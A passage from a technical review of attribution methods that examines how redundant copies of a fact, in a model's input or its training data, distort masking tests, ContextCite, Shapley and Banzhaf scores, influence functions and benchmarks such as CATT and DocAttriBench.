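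The number of answers is small, and every input in the copy group contained a copy by design. The researchers also selected the questions for this experiment, and only 81 of the 154 inputs came from the main audit sample. Among those 81, the missed share was similar, at 40% to 55%, but each model had only 10 to 14 correct answers on inputs that contained a copy.

InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 also failed a validity check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance. At most 20% of the controls that a model couldn't answer without the document were supposed to survive masking, but 20.4% did for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1. In most of these cases the fact was still somewhere in the input, often in a picture. An overlooked copy lets an answer survive both masks, which shrinks the measured effect. For the same reason, the 53% of GPT-6.1's answers that survived every mask are poor evidence that the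 model had ignored the document.

### What happens when a benchmark or a safeguard relies on one mask

Some systems already use single-region masking to decide whether to trust an answer. EVICT, for example, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the annotated region, this rule would withhold 86% of its correct answers to questions where the fact has copies, compared with 16% for controls. The model's actual citations were too inaccurate to test this properly, since only 18% of its usable boxes overlapped any instance of the fact.

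De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) used masking to create the answer key for about 296,000 question-answer pairs in *DocAttriBench*. They masked each element of a page in turn and measured how much the log of the answer's perplexity rose. Perplexity is higher when the answer is harder for a model to predict. They labeled the element whose masking caused the largest rise as the correct source. They generally discarded a question if this rise was below 0.1 or less than 0.1 above the second-largest, partly to exclude answers that appear in several places on the page.

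Yuan and colleagues compared DocAttriBench with their own annotations. Of the single-page MMLongBench-Doc questions they had annotated, the benchmark kept 78 of the 115 without a copy (68%) but only 11 of the 30 with one (37%). They had no record of why each question was missing, so the filter may not explain the whole difference. The remaining labels were mostly accurate, with 40 of 45 boxes covering the annotated region. The answer key is more reliable because the benchmark has fewer redundant cases, as with the designs that use independent features. *CiteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, also uses masking to build its key, but Yuan and colleagues did not audit it.

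### How ContextCite divides credit

ContextCite removes many sources at once, keeping each sentence or block of text with probability ½, and records how likely the model is to give its original answer. It repeats this with different random subsets, then fits a linear model that uses the presence or absence of each source to predict the log-odds of that answer. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores.

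A simplified case shows what this does to copies. Suppose that *k* sources state the same fact and the output follows the OR rule. If we fit this output directly and leave out the penalty, the weight of a copy is the average change from adding it. Adding it matters only when all the others are absent, so

$$w=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k-1}.$$

A single source gets a weight of 1. Two copies get ½ each, the same as their Shapley values. Three copies get ¼ each and four get ⅛ each, so their totals are ¾ and ½, whereas Shapley values would still add up to 1. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated that a linear model might fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions on subsets not used to fit it.

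Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the text inputs with Qwen3-4B and 128 random subsets per question. The annotated block's score averaged 10.1 when the fact had a copy and 32.8 in the controls. With copies, all instances of the fact together scored 30.6, so they split roughly the credit that a single source would have received. The best-placed annotated block had an average rank of 13 when there were copies and 2.7 in the controls, but the confidence interval for the copy group ran from 3 to 29, so a few questions probably had a large effect on that average.

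The rankings for individual questions were also unstable, with a rank correlation of only 0.46 between scores from 64 and 128 subsets. The averages are reasonable evidence that ContextCite splits credit, but a low score for one paragraph is weak evidence that the model didn't need the fact in it.

### Masking copies that a model finds

Set-level masking removes every member of *E*(*u*), but a user normally doesn't know what those members are. Yuan and colleagues therefore built a detector from Qwen2.5-VL. The model first extracts the fact and its key strings, such as a number or name, from the region under test, the question and the answer. A search then collects other text blocks that contain those strings or resemble the fact. The model checks whether each block establishes the same fact by itself. The final step masks the original region and every block that passes this check.

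They compared this with other masks on the same questions, this time covering whole blocks of text:

| Answers that survive | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated region masked | 86.2% | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| Detected copies also masked | 37.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% |
| Every annotated instance masked | 24.1% | 23.1% | 20.0% |
| Every block with a key string masked | 20.7% | 19.2% | 8.0% |

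For Qwen2.5-VL, automatic masking lowered survival by 48.3 points, which is 78% of the 62.1-point drop from masking the annotated sets. The results for the other two models were almost the same.

Masking more text could cause more errors even if the extra text is irrelevant. To control for this, the researchers masked the annotated region plus random blocks that contained no evidence and covered the same area as the detector's additions. Survival changed by less than five points in each model, a net difference of one answer out of 21 to 23. Hiding more text therefore doesn't explain the effect.

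Masking every block with a key string lowered survival further, but it covered three times as much area as the detector's masks. Only 27% of the extra blocks contained copies, compared with 61% for the detector, because a number like 41% can recur with an unrelated meaning. Masking by key string also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% for the detector, so its lower survival rate may be partly due to masking other useful text.

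The detector is less reliable on whole documents. It found 47% of the pages with known copies, or 55% after a reviewer identified ten real copies among its apparent false alarms. Both figures are below the researchers' target of 70%. The detector did better in the masking experiment because only copies within the six pages mattered. With a full report, an answer that remains after automatic masking may come from a copy that the detector missed.

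### Which copy the model read

Even perfect set-level masking shows only that an answer depends on a fact, not which instance of the fact the model used. Similarly, removing copies couldn't distinguish the two programs that follow the OR rule.

Changing a fact can provide evidence about where an answer came from that removing the fact can't. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether answers came from the supplied passages or from a model's memory, which can act as another copy of the fact. They replaced a value throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original value, it had used its memory. Across six models, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify.

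The first version of the test missed some copies of the fact. It changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a title like "2016 Summer Olympics" still gave the original year. Models could read the year in the title, and the test would wrongly attribute their answers to memory. Changing the titles too, and excluding questions that contained the value, roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

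Abbas and colleagues also tried to separate the two origins with ContextCite scores for Qwen2.5-7B, but the AUC was 0.507, about the same as guessing. They think redundancy is part of the reason, since another passage or the model's memory can supply the same value.

A tester could compare two copies of a fact by substituting a different value in only one of them. This conflict test would show which copy the model uses when they disagree, but not which one it used when they agreed. The substitution can also change how the model responds. In about a quarter of the cases with Qwen2.5-14B, the response gave both the false value and the one the model remembered, and said that the source seemed wrong.

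## Copied training examples under leave-one-out, Shapley values and influence functions

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, every copy of a fact was in the document that the model was reading. A model can also learn a fact from several copies in its training data. Testing whether one of those copies mattered requires retraining the model without it, which takes much more work than masking a paragraph. Most methods therefore score each training example separately and estimate the effect of a group from those scores. When the training data contains copies, the result depends heavily on which score a method uses.

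### Scores for *k* copies

Suppose *k* training examples are copies of one another, and the output is 1 if the training set contained at least one of them and 0 otherwise. This is the OR rule with *k* items instead of two. If *k* is 2 or more, removing one copy leaves at least one other, so each copy's leave-one-out effect is 0.

The Shapley value of a copy is its average effect on the output when the copies are added in random order. Only the first copy added changes the output, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/*k*.

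The Banzhaf value, which comes from the study of voting power, averages the same marginal contributions over sets instead of orders. For *n* items in total, the Banzhaf value of item *i* is

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

This amounts to including each other item with probability ½ and measuring what item *i* adds. As with ContextCite, which also kept each source with probability ½, a copy adds something only when the other *k* − 1 copies are absent, so it gets 1/2^(*k*−1).

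| Number of copies | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each | Banzhaf, each | Banzhaf, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Removing all the copies changes the output by 1 in every row. The copies' Shapley values always add up to 1, so anyone who knows which examples are copies can recover their combined effect by adding the values. The Banzhaf total shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows, and the leave-one-out total is zero whenever there are two or more copies.

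Another way to recover the full effect is to group the examples before scoring them, such as by website or author. If one source supplied all ten copies, removing that source changes the output by 1, and all three methods give it a score of 1. But if two sources each supplied five copies, the sources act as two copies under an OR rule, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Grouping by source therefore works only when different sources don't contain copies of the same information.

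### Copying for profit

If people are paid for their data, the choice of score affects how much they earn. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) describes a market that sells features for training models and divides the revenue among the sellers. Suppose that sellers A and B offer identical features. As in the two-copy example, both would receive nothing under leave-one-out and half each under the Shapley value. If A then lists the same feature a second time, each of the three copies earns a third of the revenue under the Shapley value, so A receives two thirds and B one third, although the model is no more accurate.

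Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, worked out which scores resist replication, meaning that a seller's copies can never earn more in total than the original alone. Their theorem assumes diminishing returns, so an item never adds more to a set than to a smaller set inside it. It also assumes that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original or another copy.

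They consider scores in which the weight of a marginal contribution depends only on the size of the set that the item joins. Let *z*(*c*) be the average amount that the seller's data adds to a set of *c* other sellers. The seller's payment is then

$$\sum_c \alpha_c\,z(c),$$

where the weights α depend on the method. Diminishing returns imply that *z*(*c*) is largest for small sets. Copying changes the weights but not *z*(*c*), so it can raise the payment only by shifting weight towards small sets. Han and colleagues prove that a score resists replication exactly when, for every size *p*, copying never increases the combined weight on sets of size 0 to *p*.

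Their example has three sellers, one of whom adds 3 when alone, 2 on average to one other seller, and 1 to both others. The Shapley value starts with equal weights of ⅓, so the payment is 2. After one copy the weights are ½, ⅓ and ⅙, and the payment rises to 2.33. The Banzhaf weights are ¼, ½ and ¼ both before and after the first copy. Their formulas also give the payments for further copies:

| Total payment to the copying seller | No copies | One added | Two added | Three added |
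|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 2 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Banzhaf | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Shapley value, the payment rises towards 3, the value of the seller's data alone, as the seller adds copies. The Banzhaf payment stays the same after the first copy and falls with each further one, so the seller never gains by copying. Leave-one-out also resists replication, but only because it assigns no payment to data that has a copy.

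Repeating a training example gives it more weight in the loss, so the assumption that extra copies add nothing is only approximately true of real training. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) tested this on handwritten digits in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*. Ten parties each contributed 1,000 images of one digit, and one party added up to 50 copies of its images. With logistic regression, accuracy on zeros rose at first and then levelled off as the zeros were copied. Copying the fours slightly lowered accuracy on zeros. Overall accuracy fell only a little in both cases.

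### The digit experiment with four replicas

Ohrimenko and colleagues then measured how copying data affects payments. An honest party held images of the digits 0 and 8, and a second party held images of 2 and 8. Together they trained a logistic regression to recognise all three digits. The second party then created as many as four replicas of itself, each with the same data. Shapley values divided the model's accuracy among the participants. The combined share of the second party and its replicas rose with each added replica, and the honest party's share fell.

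An idealised calculation shows roughly how large the effect is. Assume the model classifies a digit perfectly if any party supplied it and always gets it wrong otherwise, so that each digit is worth a third of the accuracy. The honest party gets all the credit for 0, the second party gets all the credit for 2, and the holders of 8 split the last third equally. With no replicas, each party's share is ½. With four replicas, there are six holders of 8, so the honest party's share falls to ⅓ + 1/18, or 39%, and the second party and the replicas together get 61%.

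To remove the gain from copying, Ohrimenko and colleagues kept the Shapley value but changed what it divides. In their market, each party also receives a trained model, and must pay for how much better it is than a model trained on that party's data alone. They define the value of a set *S* as

$$v(S)=G(S)+\sum_{j\in S}\big[G(S)-G(\{j\})\big],$$

where *G* is accuracy. A replica adds another term to this sum, but most of the extra value depends on the honest party's data, since replicas can't improve one another's models. In the idealised version, the honest party's share is exactly ½ for any number of replicas. In the experiment, the honest party's share also equalled the combined share of the others.

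The proof that this market resists replication assumes increasing returns, meaning that an example adds at least as much to a larger training set as to a smaller one. Han and colleagues assume the opposite. The OR rule violates increasing returns because the second copy adds less than the first. Ohrimenko and colleagues say the condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is consistent with the result of their experiment where both parties held images of the digit 8.

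### Payment and attribution

A score that resists replication makes sense for payments because sellers can copy their data for almost nothing, but in attribution the same property can hide a cause. In the idealised digit example, the second party's Banzhaf value is 0.5 without replicas. With four replicas, the five identical datasets have a combined Banzhaf value of only 0.16. The model still depends on this data as much as before, since removing all five datasets would make it fail on every image of a 2 and lower accuracy by a third, just as removing the original would have done before it was copied.

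Copies in ordinary training data are often unrelated to payment. For example, many websites may carry the same news report. If a model learned a fact from ten of these copies, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512 under the OR rule, so a single document that changes the output by 1% would rank above all ten. Someone looking for the source of a harmful behaviour could miss the documents that caused it.

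The Shapley value is safer in this case because the total is still correct, although each of the ten documents gets only a tenth of it. Its weakness in a market matters less here, provided nobody is adding copies to raise a score. Scores for single examples cannot give the full answer, because they must either count the shared effect many times or divide it into parts that may look small.

### Adding and removing copies under influence functions

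In the formula for influence functions, let *u*ᵢ be the gradient of example *i*'s loss multiplied by the inverse Hessian. Removing example *i* from *N* examples then shifts the parameters by about *u*ᵢ/*N*. If *f* is a test loss, the estimated change in *f* from removing a group *S* is

$$\Delta f\approx\frac1N\,\nabla f^{\top}\sum_{i\in S}u_i.$$

A positive value means the loss goes up when the group is removed. The formula uses the same Hessian and the same gradient of *f* for every example, so the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Since *k* identical examples have identical gradients, removing all of them has *k* times the estimated effect of removing one.

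Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term. They still assume that the parameter shifts add up, so the total shift is *u*_S/*N*, where *u*_S is the sum of the *u*ᵢ. But they also take into account that *f* curves as the parameters move. If *H*_f is the matrix of second derivatives of *f*, the estimate becomes

$$\Delta f_{\text{remove}}\approx\frac1N\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S.$$

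The new term expands into a sum over pairs of examples, in which the pair *i* and *j* contributes *u*ᵢᵀ*H*_f *u*ⱼ. This contribution is large and positive if the two examples move the parameters in similar directions and the loss curves upwards along those directions.

Adding a group shifts the parameters the opposite way, by −*u*_S/*N*. That reverses the sign of the first term but leaves the second unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel:

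$$\Delta f_{\text{add}}\approx-\frac1N\nabla f^{\top}u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^{\top}H_f\,u_S.$$

For *k* identical examples, the first term grows in proportion to *k* and the second in proportion to *k*². Suppose that for one example the first term is 0.10 in size and the second is 0.01. For five copies they are 0.50 and 0.25:

| Change in test loss | Summed influence | With the interaction term |
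|---|---|---|
| Remove five copies of a helpful example | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| Add five copies of a helpful example | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Remove five copies of a harmful example | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Add five copies of a harmful example | +0.50 | +0.75 |

In every row, the sum overstates falls in the loss and understates rises. Near-duplicates therefore seem too valuable to someone choosing data to add, but not important enough to someone estimating the effect of removing them. These errors occur when the loss curves upwards in the relevant directions, and they reverse when it curves downwards.

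Heo and colleagues show that, for logistic regression with two classes, the pairwise term depends on whether two similar examples have the same label. If they do, they are redundant, so adding both helps less than the sum of their separate effects. Adding both helps more than that sum if their labels differ, because together they indicate where the boundary between the classes lies.

### Tests against retraining

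Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with leave-group-out retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. They used logistic regression on MNIST digits, a small fully connected network on four datasets (MNIST, images of clothing, the strength of concrete and measurements from Parkinson's patients), and the convolutional network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 photographs. For each combination they made 50 groups, each with 400 training examples (100 for the small concrete dataset). A group consisted of a random example and the examples for which the model's output was most similar. They removed each group, retrained from scratch and measured the change in average test loss.

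The interaction-aware estimates had the highest rank correlation with the true changes in all six cases. The correlation for summed influence ranged from strong on MNIST to near zero in the harder cases. Adding the interaction term raised the correlation by as much as 0.67. Summing the scores from TRAK, or from TracIn, which adds up gradient products over training, worked about as well as summing influence functions.

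These groups were chosen to be difficult to estimate with a sum, so the improvement would probably be smaller for random groups. All the groups within each combination were also the same size, so the test shows that the method can correctly rank groups of similar examples, but not that its estimates grow correctly as the number of copies increases.

A second experiment tested the formula for adding data. Heo and colleagues chose 13,534 examples, 5% of a pool of instructions and responses, to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B for each of seven tasks. Their procedure picks one example at a time and penalises candidates that would move the parameters in the same direction as those already chosen. They repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds.

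| How the examples were chosen | Average over seven tasks | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| Highest summed influence | 57.3 | 19.4 |
| LESS (similar gradients) | 61.2 | 41.8 |
| RDS+ (similar internal representations) | 61.1 | 58.4 |
| NV-Embed (similar text embeddings) | 61.8 | 58.0 |
| Interaction-aware influence | 66.9 | 52.7 |

The second and last rows give the most direct comparison because their methods differ only in the interaction term. Data selected without this term did worse than random data on six of the seven tasks, while data selected with it did better than random on all seven and gave the best result on five. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, the examples with the highest influence came from only a few of the ten classes when the selection was small, whereas the interaction-aware selection was as varied as a random one.

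This is good evidence that redundancy harms selection by summed influence, but only indirect evidence about attribution, because a varied set of examples can be useful for training even if the estimated effect of each one is wrong. The two methods based on similar representations or embeddings did better on grade-school mathematics, which Heo and colleagues attribute to the similarity of its problems.

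### Finding the most influential group

So far the group was given. It is harder to find the *k* training examples whose removal would change an output the most. A large dataset has too many possible groups to try them all, so a common shortcut is to score each example once and take the *k* highest. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this shortcut can fail even in linear regression with exact leave-one-out effects.

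One cause of failure is amplification, where a group has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' effects. The formula for copies uses an example's leverage *h*, which measures how strongly its own label affects the model's prediction for it. If there are *c* identical copies, Hu and colleagues show that

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all }c\text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one}}=\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}.$$

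This is always more than *c*, and it grows without limit as *h* approaches 1/*c*.

For example, a regression has one feature and no intercept. Five identical examples have *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, and the others have *y* = 0 and squared *x* values that sum to 5/3. The fitted slope is 5/(5 + 5/3) = 0.75. Removing one copy lowers it to 4/(4 + 5/3) = 0.706, a drop of 0.044, because the four remaining copies keep it close to its original value. Removing all five lowers it to 0. Each copy has a leverage of 0.15, so the formula gives 5 × 0.85/0.25 = 17 for the ratio of the second drop to the first, which matches 0.75/0.044.

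Heo and colleagues' interaction term doesn't help if the output *f* is the prediction at *x* = 1. That prediction equals the slope, so it has no curvature and the interaction term is zero. The error is in the parameter shift, which summed influence estimates as 0.19 instead of 0.75. If *f* is instead half the squared error on a test example identical to the copies, removing the copies raises *f* by 0.469. Summed influence predicts a rise of 0.047, and adding the interaction term increases that estimate only to 0.064.

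Other corrections improve the estimated shift itself. In linear regression the true shift for *c* copies is the summed influence multiplied by

$$1+ch+(ch)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-ch}.$$

Summed influence uses only the first term. A second-order method that Basu and others published in 2020 uses the first two. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, take a different approach and subtract the removed examples' contribution to the curvature of the training loss. Applied to this regression, without the damping that neural networks need, their correction gives the exact answer:

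| Estimate of the drop in slope after removing all five copies | |
|---|---|
| Summed influence | 0.19 |
| Summed leave-one-out effects | 0.22 |
| First two terms of the series | 0.33 |
| Choi and colleagues' correction | 0.75 |
| True drop | 0.75 |

Results are less predictable for neural networks. In Heo and colleagues' tests, the 2020 method was unstable, and combining it with their own interaction term either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. Choi and colleagues report better estimates than summed influence on three image datasets, with models including ResNet-9. However, they compared the estimates with the more local change that influence functions approximate, not with the effect of ordinary retraining. They also drew their groups at random rather than using sets of near-copies.

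### Cancellation and adaptive search

The shortcut can also fail through cancellation, where removing two examples has less effect than removing one of them. In one of Hu and colleagues' regressions, removing either of the two points with the largest individual effects alone moved a prediction in the same direction. But once the more influential one was gone, removing the other moved the prediction back. Scoring each point once, with all the others present, can't detect this.

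Scores can also cancel when they are summed. Choi and colleagues point out that a group's total influence may be near zero because every member has a weak effect, or because large positive and negative effects offset each other. To tell these cases apart, they calculate the variance of the group's influence scores, and they find that summed influence tends to be less accurate when this variance is high. The sum can still be wrong when the variance is low. Exact copies have identical scores, so their variance is zero, yet in the regression above their summed influence was wrong by a factor of four.

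Adaptive greedy search addresses the first kind of cancellation. It removes the most influential example, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples and repeats until the group is large enough. Gong and colleagues similarly remeasured attention heads after removing the primary ones. Hu and colleagues prove that, for the type of regression they study, this search finds the best pair when the two highest-scoring examples partly cancel, provided that the best pair includes the most influential single example.

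They also compared adaptive search with one-pass scoring in a linear regression on concrete strength, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network on MNIST. In all three, the groups found by adaptive search were more influential on average at every group size they tried. Adaptive search takes more computation because it refits the model after every removal, so they had to use an approximate version for the neural network.

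Adaptive search can still fail when the problem is amplification. In another of Hu and colleagues' regressions, two points with large errors had the greatest individual effects, but the most influential pair consisted of two other points, which were similar and had high leverage. A greedy search starts with one of the two large-error points and keeps it, so it misses that pair. Under the OR rule, a greedy search doesn't favor any of the *k* copies, since each has a leave-one-out effect of 0 until the other *k* − 1 are removed. Finding the copies requires grouping similar examples first and then testing each group as a whole.

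## Synthetic facts taught by one to fifty training documents

The copies in those regressions were identical, but documents that teach a language model the same fact usually differ in wording, length and format. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a testbed for this situation, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), in which one to fifty documents teach each fact.

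### The invented facts

Yu and colleagues invented the facts, so a model can learn them only from the benchmark's documents. In the first task, Function Bindings, each fact concerns a new function that always returns the same value. For example, f2 returns v2 for every whole number. Both names are new tokens in the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven genres, including tutorials, cheat sheets and software tests. The documents average about 250 tokens, and each shows the function applied to four inputs.

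In the second task, Routing Rules, objects go to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on one of four yes-or-no properties. For example, a suitcase might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. Each document phrases the rule differently and lists the same eight worked cases in a different order.

A model can't answer the test queries by reciting a document. The function queries have the form "The output of f2(67) is", and neither that phrase nor inputs from 1 to 100 occur in the documents that teach the facts. The routing queries use new nouns, such as "valise", and combinations of properties outside the eight cases.

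The number of documents per fact (*N*), the number of facts, and the presence of distractors vary separately. A distractor is a line that copies the format of a query but describes another function, such as "The output of g2(31) is v2". Function Bindings has a version with one distractor for every fact document, while Routing Rules has no distractors.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters, three times on each dataset, changing the order of the documents each time. Most of their results are for 50 facts. Without distractors, the models answered 89% of function queries correctly after training on one document per fact, and all of them with five or more. On Routing Rules, accuracy rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with fifty. Training also damaged the models' general ability, lowering scores on a broad exam by 16 to 30 percentage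 points in the three models they checked. CATT may therefore be a poor guide to models that learn facts in ordinary training.

### Recall@N and its chance level

For a query about fact *f*, an attribution method ranks every training document. Recall@N is the share of the *N* documents about *f* that appear in the top *N* places:

$$\text{Recall@}N=\frac{|\,\text{top }N\ \cap\ \text{documents about }f\,|}{N}.$$

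A perfect ranking scores 1. With *F* facts and no distractors, the training set has *FN* documents, so a random ranking puts each correct document in the top *N* with probability

$$\frac{N}{FN}=\frac1F.$$

With 50 facts, the chance level is therefore 2% whether each fact has one document or fifty. Distractors double the training set and lower the chance level to 1%. Neither figure depends on *N*, so a change in the chance level can't explain a fall in recall as *N* grows.

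These results are for Function Bindings without distractors. Grad-Dot takes the dot product of the query and document gradients and, unlike EK-FAC and TRAK, doesn't correct for curvature. EK-FAC and TRAK make this correction in different ways. BM25 matches words and doesn't use the model.

| Recall@N | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
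| TRAK with less compression | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

TRAK falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC from 0.70 to 0.45. Much of TRAK's decline comes from compressing each gradient to 4,000 numbers, since a version that keeps 126,976 falls only to about half. Grad-Dot starts at chance and improves slightly, so redundancy mainly hurts the methods that worked with a single document.

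The number of times a model trained on each document also changes along each row. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so a model trained on each document 200 times when *N* was 1 but only four times when *N* was 50. The reduced repetition may account for some of the decline. Keeping the repetitions constant would have created a different problem, because the model would have trained on each fact fifty times as much when *N* was 50 as when *N* was 1.

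Adding distractors lowered TRAK's recall to 0.01 or less and EK-FAC's to between 0.01 and 0.18. BM25 still scored at least 0.89, because the function's name appears in the query and in every document about that function but in no distractor. On Routing Rules, BM25 scored perfectly and no gradient method exceeded 0.32. A simple word search therefore finds the supporting documents in CATT better than methods that examine the model. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier try to weaken this shortcut with 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles, paraphrased sources, and decoys on the same topic that lack the answer.

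Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters much less than the number of documents per fact. That holds for most methods but not for EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, its recall fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of facts doubled from 50 to 100. This drop is larger than the one between one document per fact and fifty.

### Evidence in a few tokens

A document's loss is the average of its tokens' losses, so its attribution score is an average of token scores. In a document about f2, only a few tokens state the value. Yu and colleagues argue that the other tokens dilute this evidence, and they change two parts of the calculation.

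The first change concerns the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Language models normally train on the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*. The negative log-odds loss is −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Their derivatives with respect to *p* are −1/*p* and −1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), and both losses depend on the parameters only through *p*, so

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

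The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is half as large as the log-odds gradient at *p* = 0.5 and a hundredth as large at *p* = 0.99. A model that has learned the fact predicts v2 with near certainty, so the tokens that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the cross-entropy score, while irrelevant words that are hard to predict still contribute. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) had earlier described a related problem called saturation, in which a model already knows a fact before fine-tuning, so its gradients on that fact stay close to zero throughout.

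Yu and colleagues therefore use log-odds gradients for the documents but leave the curvature estimate unchanged. TRAK also starts from log-odds gradients, but it then multiplies each document's score by one minus the document's average token probability. Yu and colleagues drop this factor. In one routing example, using log-odds moved a supporting document from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12, and the highest-scoring tokens changed from item names to the words that named the queue.

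The second change is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. Yu and colleagues tried both changes on Grad-Dot, using one model trained on 50 documents per fact plus distractors:

| Recall@N | Cross-entropy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Average over the top ten tokens | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Without distractors, log-odds alone raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.11 to 1.00. Distractors make the second change, averaging only the highest-scoring tokens, necessary mainly because they are so short. Suppose ten tokens in a 240-token document score 1 and the rest score 0, for an average of 0.04. A 12-token distractor with one token that scores 1 and the rest 0 averages 0.08, so it ranks higher. When only the top ten tokens in each are averaged, the document scores 1 and the distractor scores 0.1.

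Summing the token scores instead of averaging them also corrects most of this error. With distractors and log-odds gradients, EK-FAC's recall was 0.18 for the mean of all tokens, 0.99 for the sum and 1.00 for the top ten, averaged over the values of *N*. Much of what Yu and colleagues call dilution is therefore a penalty on long documents.

With both changes, Grad-Dot and EK-FAC scored at least 0.98 on Function Bindings at every *N*, with or without distractors. Redundancy remained a problem on Routing Rules. EK-FAC did best there, but its recall fell from 0.87 with five documents per rule to 0.20 with thirty, and was 0.41 with fifty.

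### Support and necessity

CATT counts all *N* documents about a fact as correct. This is sensible for testing whether a method finds documents that support the fact, but not for measuring whether any one of them was necessary.

Under an exact OR rule, documents that share a fact have leave-one-out effects of 0, just like documents about other facts. A method that measured these effects perfectly would tie all the documents, and breaking the tie at random would give an expected recall of 2%. With one document per fact, the same method would have a recall of 100%. The recall of a perfect measure of necessity would therefore fall even more steeply than TRAK's. Shapley values would rank every supporting document above the rest, giving a recall of 100% at any *N*.

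Results from CATT's own models suggest that most of the fifty documents are unnecessary. The datasets are nested, so the *N* = 5 dataset contains the first five of the fifty. Models trained on those five answered every function query correctly. But they were trained on each document 40 times instead of four, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the other 45 were removed and nothing else changed.

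Low recall can therefore mean that a method missed the supporting documents, or that it correctly gave them small scores because other documents taught the same fact. The factor 1 − *p* in the cross-entropy gradient helps make these scores small. Once other copies have taught the model a fact, the gradient is small because another training step on that fact changes little. Removing the factor makes supporting documents easier to find, but the scores no longer estimate how the model would respond to a small change in a document's weight, because the model was trained on cross-entropy.

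It is also unclear whether distractors should always count as wrong answers. With ten documents per fact, adding distractors lowered average accuracy from 100% to 78%, although the models trained with them also ran for twice as many steps. In some retrained models, every error that Yu and colleagues inspected was a function name where a value belonged. Documents that show what kind of token should follow "is" could therefore affect whether an answer is correct, even if they don't mention the function in the query.

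### Removing documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues retrained models without the top-ranked documents for FTRACE-TREX but not for CATT. Akyürek and colleagues made the FTRACE-TREX dataset from Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they express. A language model learns to fill in a missing subject or object, and each query has an average of 83 supporting training examples, called proponents. Attribution tests use queries that the model answered wrongly before fine-tuning and correctly afterwards.

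Park and colleagues had found that BM25 identified proponents in this dataset much better than TRAK did. But they also found that removing TRAK's choices before retraining lowered accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and 12% for the proponents themselves.

Yu and colleagues repeated the test with 50 facts that had 11,522 proponents in total. For each method, they removed the same number of examples from a set of about 1.56 million. They then retrained the mT5-small model, using eight random seeds for each gradient method and three for BM25 and the proponents. Control models retrained with nothing removed answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average, so measuring the drop from 100% would have overstated the effect of removal.

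| Examples removed | Drop in accuracy (points) | Proponents removed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, original | 8 | 13% |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% |
| EK-FAC, original | 30 | 17% |
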